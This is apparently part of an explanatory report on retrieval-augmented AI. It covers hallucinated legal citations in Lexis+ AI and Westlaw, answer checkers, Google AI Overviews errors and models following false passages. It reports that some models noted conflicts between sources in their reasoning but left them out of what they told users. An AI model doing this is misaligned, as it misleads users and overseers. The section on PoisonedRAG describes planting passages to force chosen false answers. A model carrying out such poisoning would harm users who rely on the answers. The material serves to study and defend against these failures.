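A citation can mislead even if it is "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case is irrelevant.

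Their standard is also stricter than faithfulness. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model summarizes it accurately, the answer is faithful to the text in the prompt, but they count it as misgrounded. This suits legal research, where the user wants to know the law that applies, not just what the search found.

### Three answers taken apart

One question concerned a driver who cannot produce identification. Lexis+ AI replied that the police may make a limited search of the car for it, described a California case called *Arturo D.* as upholding such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*. But *Lopez* is the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

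Similarity search makes this mistake easy. A court that overrules a rule usually has to describe it first, so the opinion contains a passage that closely matches a question about the rule. The passage that rejects the rule may be pages away and mostly about precedent. Lexis+ AI shows users which documents it retrieved but not which parts the model received, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model received the part of *Lopez* that overruled the older case and failed to use it, or never received that part.

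In another exchange, a user asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues think the order was close to the question in embedding space because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short text uses the word "judge" nine times. The answer credited the case to Wilgarten, then mentioned "Judge Ellis's decision".

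The tools usually handled false premises better than this. In the graded test, they were most accurate on those questions, and agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to only 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and none of Westlaw's. Ask Practical Law AI failed worse in a trial run that the team left out of the results. The user assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, when she had joined the majority. The tool explained that she dissented because of her views on international copyright.

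Westlaw's tool retrieved the relevant passage of *Bragg v. Linden Research* but attributed a party's statement to the court. It wrote that the court had recognized users' intellectual property in things they made in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited describes an announcement by Linden, the company being sued.

Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinated answers by likely cause. An answer can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

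| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source does not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The two main products have different problems. Nearly half of Lexis+ AI's failures involved a poor search. Westlaw's search usually found relevant material, but its model misread that material in about 40 of some 67 hallucinated answers, and a better search engine would do little for those 40. The team made these judgments without seeing inside either system, though, and *Lopez* shows how hard it can be to tell a search failure from a misreading.

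### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the team had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its purpose. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) prints this statement and Stanford's reply that the company had refused repeated requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) raised the related objection that the executive's "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool, which the team had not tested.

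Thomson Reuters then granted access to its preferred product, which gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often.

The company responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third, more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The procedure is sensible, but outsiders cannot check the result without the questions and grades.

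The 90% and the 42% could both be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and did not count incomplete answers as accurate. They write that they were testing whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the companies claimed, not estimating how often the tools fail in everyday use. Their evidence is enough to reject the companies' claim. A law firm deciding whether to buy a tool needs the everyday failure rate, but only the vendors know which questions their customers ask.

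LexisNexis argued that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that its promise covered only linked citations, meaning those the company has matched to a document in its collection. It also said that a new version released in late April 2024 had fixed many of the problems, and the team agrees that its results do not cover that version. LexisNexis still advertised the study, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, as a win over its competitor.

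### Tests of newer tools

The products have changed a lot since then. LLRX's April 2026 article *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates Lexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025), and recommends caution in applying it to current tools.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer features from both companies that survey the law of all 50 states at once. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance. The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who compile these rules every year. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that the key confirms, and recall is the share of the rules in the key that the tool found.

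| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI (Protégé) | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best standard RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, a research tool for statutes | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool found most of the rules but also reported 596 that the key does not list. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Alaska has no law allowing this, but Westlaw AI answered yes and cited unrelated sections. Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list, although Alabama does have such a law.

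Some of the team had built STARA, so the comparison is not neutral. The team found that the Labor Department's lawyers had overlooked real laws, and correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, though it would probably help Westlaw, which answered yes to most questions, and hurt Lexis+ AI, which seldom did. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut most of the explanation that the other tools received.

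A survey of 50 states is a different task from a single research question, so these figures don't show whether the 17% and 33% have gone up or down. They do show that the companies' newer tools could still cite sections that did not support the answer. STARA probably does better partly because it attaches definitions, cross-references and parent sections to each provision before a model reads it. This is much like adding "see also 4.6, part-time staff" to the handbook's carry-over rule.

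Lawyers report the same kind of error in ordinary use. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools about temporary insanity in Missouri. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases did not say what the tools claimed. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These are single incidents, so they cannot show how often such errors occur.

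General chatbots also still produce false citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that pointed to no real case, or to a case with a different name, fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures exclude real cases cited for something they do not say.

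### Checking the answer after the model has written it

Because a model can misuse good passages, many systems add a check between the model and the user. A system can use an abstention threshold like Google's to decide whether to answer at all. A claim checker splits the finished answer into statements, uses a model to test each one against its cited passages, and removes or flags those that fail.

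Suppose the handbook assistant tells the part-time employee that she can carry over three days (citing section 4.6), that the days expire on 31 March (citing 4.2), and that her manager can extend the deadline (also citing 4.2). The checker should remove the third claim, which the handbook does not support. But if it compared the first claim only with section 4.6, it would remove that claim too, because the five-day limit is in 4.2. The checker therefore needs every passage a claim depends on. Incomplete citations, which were common in the tests with numbered lines, can make it delete correct answers.

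Developers often use small, fast models for this job. A standard test for them is RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked every unsupported stretch of text. Results usually take the form of an F1 score, which combines precision $p$ (the share of flags that are right) and recall $r$ (the share of errors that the checker flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

One such checker, LettuceDetect-large, gets an F1 of 0.79 for deciding whether an answer contains an unsupported statement, and 0.62 for marking the exact words. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Fast and Faithful* and point out that RAGTruth's longest document has only 2,632 tokens. Contracts often have 15,000 to 30,000, and most checkers of this type read about 8,000, so they can miss the clause that would show whether a statement is supported.

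Their own verifier reads up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, with errors planted by a model in half of the answers. It caught 55% of the planted errors, compared with 6% for a checker limited to 8,000 tokens. It takes about 63 milliseconds to process a text of 24,000 tokens. On RAGTruth's short documents it did slightly worse than LettuceDetect, scoring 0.77 for whole answers and 0.53 for exact words.

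With a recall of 55%, the verifier still missed nearly half the errors. The F1 of 0.50 implies a precision of about 46%, so more than half of what it flagged was sound. The shorter checker's result is also a little odd, because a checker that cannot see the supporting text should flag too much, and this one flagged almost nothing. The truncation may also have cut off part of the answers, since the answer comes last in the input.

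Larger models with search tools catch more errors, at a higher cost. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a test from 1,300 legal excerpts with 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them containing errors. A GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases caught 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 of 55.0%. That implies a precision of about 41%, or roughly six false alarms in every ten flags. In a document with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false. Outside this test, the agent also found several real citation errors in briefs filed with state supreme courts before language models came into use.

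The agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings (a holding is what the court decided), but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Some failures occurred because page numbers and some opinions are hard to get without a commercial subscription. People who represent themselves in court have the same difficulty.

None of these checkers would reliably catch the *Arturo D.* error. If the passage in the prompt is the part of *Lopez* that describes the old rule, it supports the statement that police may search the car, and a checker that compares them will approve the statement. Magesh and colleagues graded by hand partly because, for many of the errors they found, the cited document did not show that the answer was wrong. A later case had replaced it, or it did not bind the court in question.

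Catching such errors takes information about the document that is not in its text, and legal publishers have some of it. Westlaw's KeyCite service puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. But Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. They suspect that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out the red-flagged ones. If so, the check removed the citation that could have warned readers but kept the false statement, making it harder to verify.

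*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether the text of a source supports each important claim, whether the source applies to the right place, date and court, and whether it still has authority. A staff handbook needs a simpler version of this test. Every section could carry a date, and the checker could reject any claim based on a section the company has replaced.

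## Wrong, conflicting and planted documents

A search can work as designed and still return a false passage. Neither a test for sufficient context nor a check of the answer against the passage will catch the error. Some false passages are out of date, some are jokes, and some were planted to make the model give a wrong answer.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing all its users in the United States AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes from highly ranked web pages. Within days people were sharing bad ones, including advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Digital Trends traced the glue advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

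Another overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" According to Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, almost nobody had asked this before, and hardly any web page dealt with it seriously. One page that did address it was a satirical piece on a geological software company's website, and the overview linked to it faithfully. Google also wrote that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", because they show only information that top web results support. That is fair by the faithfulness standard, but the answer about rocks was still a hallucination by the factual standard.

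Google responded partly by filtering sources. It limited satire, restricted the use of forum posts and other user-generated content, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question. The company acknowledged that forums are often a great source of first-hand information, so the filter must also remove some good text, but it gave no figures.

9to5Google reported that some overviews then repeated the glue advice based on news articles about the original mistake. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, compared the episode with the pranks that once made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". An article about an error has to repeat the error, so it closely matches the question. The court opinion that overruled *Arturo D.* matched a question about the old rule for the same reason.

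The answers have improved since then. For the New York Times, the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 searches using short factual questions from OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. Google objected that the questions contain errors and don't reflect what people search for, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026).

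Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not support rose from 37% to 56%. About 40% of all answers were therefore both correct and supported by their links, down from 54%.

One of the remaining errors came from a source that contradicted itself. When a tester asked in which year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. Razomua.media reports that two of its three sources did not contain the date and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave two different ones. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models detected disagreement between documents about 90% of the time. The order of the documents still affected their answers, and models were less likely to revise an existing belief when a document supporting it came first.

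### Correct beliefs against false passages

A passage about public facts, unlike one about a company's leave rules, can conflict with what the model already knows. Early experiments gave different results on which source models follow. In a 2021 study by Longpre and others, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while in a later study by Xie and others they followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the false text, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Longpre's team swapped one name for another and left the rest of the passage unchanged, so the details no longer fitted. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.

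In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how wrong a passage can be before a model rejects it. They had six models answer about 1,300 questions closed-book, on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, then supplied a passage with the answer changed. They multiplied or divided numbers by up to ten, and altered names slightly, significantly or comically, for example changing Miami to Fort Lauderdale, the fictitious Marisole or "Miameme". The table shows percentages for three of the models. In the remaining cases the model gave a third answer.

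| Model | Model right, passage false: followed passage | Model right, passage false: kept its answer | Model wrong, passage true: followed passage | Model wrong, passage true: kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o dropped correct answers for false ones almost twice as often. This suggests that a model can resist false text without rejecting true text.

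The further a false value was from a model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the study's medical reference. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 30 after reading the true passage and 45 after reading a false one. When the passage gave 300, an error that a reader would probably have caught too, it answered 20 again.

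The team also measured the model's confidence in its closed-book answer, as the average probability it gave to the answer's tokens. Across subjects and models, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in that probability. At the steepest rate, a model that was 90% sure would follow the passage 18 points less often than one that was 50% sure, so even high confidence gives only partial protection against a wrong passage.

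### What newer models do

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six later models on 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer, and one that left the question open. The standard prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted. The table shows how often, in percent, five of the models adopted the false answer.

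| Model | Facts it knew, standard prompt | Facts it knew, prompt with a warning | Events after its training, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 13.8 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 12.9 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 29.8 | 93.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 47.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 53.5 | 94.1 |

GPT-5.1, the newest of these models, still abandoned a third of its correct answers. On questions about events after its training, it adopted almost every false answer, because its training data contained little that could contradict the passage.

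The warning told the model that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that the model's own knowledge took precedence. It reduced false answers for every model, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point on the older events. On recent events, which Lai and Huang tested only with o4-mini, the warning cut false answers from 82.3% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

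A prompt that asked the model to check the passage before answering did worse than one with no check. On events from before its training ended, GPT-5.1's rate of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it abstained. The prompt also told the model to base its answer primarily on the passage, and a well-written false passage easily passes a check for relevance and consistency. Without the check, that instruction increased false answers in all five models tested.

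"Use only the handbook below" is a priority rule of this kind. It suits a handbook because the warning could let a model replace the company's leave rule with whatever is common elsewhere.

Gemini both wrote the passages and graded the answers. A second model agreed with its grades on 92% of a sample, but no person checked them.

In tests, somewhat newer models followed false statements even more often. Jeripity Venkata put a false sentence before each question, in the form "The director of this film is X". GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. On the 279 questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly closed-book, it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the prompt quoted its own correct answer.

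The models resisted the false sentence more when their earlier answer appeared as their own turn in the conversation. In that setup, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 94.6% of the most obscure facts and 71.0% of the best-known ones. When told to use their own knowledge instead of the document, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 followed the document only 6 to 8% of the time. The prompts are artificial, and a model might reasonably take a lone sentence before a question as a premise.

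That instruction worked much less well with full passages. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge while a passage was in the prompt. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. For example, if the model's own answer is that an asteroid's ejected boulder carved the grooves on the Martian moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that the pull of Mars made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did. Many of these questions have more than one defensible answer, so switching to the passage's answer was not always an error.

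A model could also tell the user that its sources disagree. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, false documents on health, economics and psychology. The documents contradicted facts that all five models had already got right. Each came with a realistic task, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The five models rated the plausibility themselves, so a specialist might rank the documents differently.

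In a multiple-choice version of the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but omitted it from their explanation to the user. An operator who can read the reasoning could catch some of these cases.

### Why following the documents usually pays

Obedience to the supplied text makes false documents effective, but it is also what makes retrieval useful. Let $q$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly closed-book, $r$ the share it answers correctly with a true passage, and $f$ the share of passages that are false. A model that always follows the passage is right $r(1-f)$ of the time, and a model that always ignores it is right $q$ of the time. Following is better whenever

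$$f<1-\frac{q}{r}$$

On ClashEval's questions, GPT-4o had a $q$ of 46.7% and an $r$ of 94.1%, so following the passages is the better policy until about half of them are false. On the news questions, where $q$ was only 8.8%, it is better until about 91% are false, a share that few collections reach.

The mix of true and false passages in a test largely determines which method looks best. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that GenRead, which never reads the supplied document, had the highest total score on ClashEval, where 89% of the passages are false. On the true passages, it scored 54 points below the paper's own method. AdaCAD, which gives a passage more influence when it differs from the model's own answer, did very well on true passages but scored 12 points below a plain reader on false ones.

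An attacker can get around this average, because changing the answer to one chosen question only requires control of the passages that the search returns for it. For that question, $f$ is then close to 100%, however accurate the rest of the collection is.

### A handful of texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this on a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each of 100 questions, they chose a false answer and added five passages supporting it. They assumed an attacker who could neither read the collection nor query the answering model. The system gave the chosen false answer to 97% of the questions, whether PaLM 2 or GPT-4 wrote the answers. With a collection of 21 million passages, the rate was between 94% and 100%, depending on the set of questions.

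A large collection offers little protection because the search returns only the passages closest to the question, and a planted passage has to outrank only those. In the main test, about 96% of the passages that reached the model were planted, so the true text was usually missing and the model answered from the planted ones. The planted passages changed at most 0.4% of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so routine accuracy checks would probably not have revealed them.

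More elaborate systems were somewhat harder to mislead. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved text before using it, gave the false answer 73 to 87% of the time. They mainly check relevance, and planted passages are relevant. An agent that chose its own searches gave the false answer 52 to 72% of the time.

The answering models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the threat remains. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *DenialRAG* (2026) both describe attacks that need only one planted text per question. *DenialRAG* adds that newer models may be better at resisting a passage that merely asserts a different answer. Lai and Huang's results suggest that such resistance would help least with recent or private facts, which are the main reason for using retrieval.

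### Defences and their price

Zou and colleagues tried several defences. The table gives the results for HotpotQA questions with five planted passages each.

| Defence | Questions that got the attacker's answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | |
| Reword the question before searching | 93% | One more model call |
| Remove identical texts | 99% | Almost none |
| Retrieve 50 passages instead of 5 | 41% | Ten times as much retrieved text |

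They also tried filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability. Planted passages can be as fluent as genuine ones, so a filter strict enough to catch most of them would also discard a large share of the real collection.

Retrieving more passages helped most, because the five planted ones then made up only a tenth of the text, but it also brings in more distractors. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off by adding four similar documents to the one that held the answer. GPT-4o then replaced a correct answer with one from a false passage less often (38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%), but its accuracy with true passages fell from 94.1% to 92.2%. Claude Opus improved less on false passages, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and its accuracy with true passages fell further, from 93.9% to 84.3%.

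They also tried a method that uses only the model's confidence. The model answers with and without the passage, and the system keeps the answer given without it if that answer's tokens are relatively more probable. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a test where most passages were false. But it also raised the rate at which the model kept its own wrong answer despite a true passage, from 2.1% to 8.5%. For Llama 3, that rate rose from 2.1% to 18.8%. In an ordinary collection, where most passages are true, the method could cause more errors than it prevents.

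Another defence, which Chong Xiang and others proposed in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, of which five support the true answer, two are planted and three don't address the question. A simple vote then gives the true answer, five to two. But if all the retrieved passages are planted, as nearly all were in the main PoisonedRAG test, the vote gives the wrong answer. The vote also fails when only one genuine document covers the subject and two planted ones contradict it.

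A simple vote among separate answers can give the wrong result even when nobody is attacking. The handbook's carry-over rule alone gives five days, and the part-time rule alone gives no number. A vote would therefore tell the part-time employee "five", although the two sections together give the correct answer of three. In MultiHop-RAG, the news test, about 88% of the questions need two or more articles, so combining separate answers would have to do more than count votes.

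Zou and colleagues did not test graph-based systems. A graph might dilute a planted claim if many genuine documents describe the same entity. But a system that builds its graph automatically could also extract the claim as a relation, merge it into an entity's description and carry it into a community report, where nobody can see which document it came from. The operator would then have to remove the planted document and rebuild every description and report that drew on it. People who write a graph by hand avoid this risk, but Tang and colleagues note that such structures need rewriting as their field changes.

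### Who can change the text

Zou and colleagues list three ways to plant documents: edits to Wikipedia, websites that a search engine indexes, and insiders who can add to a company's private documents. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A fixed template that staff have reviewed blocks the first two unless the reviewers copy in bad text. An insider who can edit the template is more dangerous, because a false sentence in it reaches the model with every question.

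Another advantage of the template is that planted text can't push out the true text. If someone adds a false leave rule to the handbook, the genuine section 4.2 is still in the prompt, so the model may detect the contradiction. The template could instruct the model to report disagreements between sections.

A fixed template also goes out of date, and then everyone who asks gets the same wrong answer. Suppose a company reviews its template every 13 weeks, a rule changes at a random moment, and ten employees a week ask about it. On average, the old rule stays in the template for six and a half weeks and produces about 65 wrong answers. An index that refreshes every night would produce about one, but it would add a planted document just as quickly.

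The company could add a review step to the index, or refresh the template whenever a rule changes. The security of either method depends mostly on who approves the text before a model can read it. At two minutes a page, one person can read a 50-page handbook in under two hours. The 1.2 million tokens of news articles in MultiHop-RAG come to about 3,000 pages, or 100 hours of reading, and a collection that size changes during the review. The operator of such a collection has to approve sources instead of individual texts, as Google did when it restricted forum posts, and an approved source can still be wrong.
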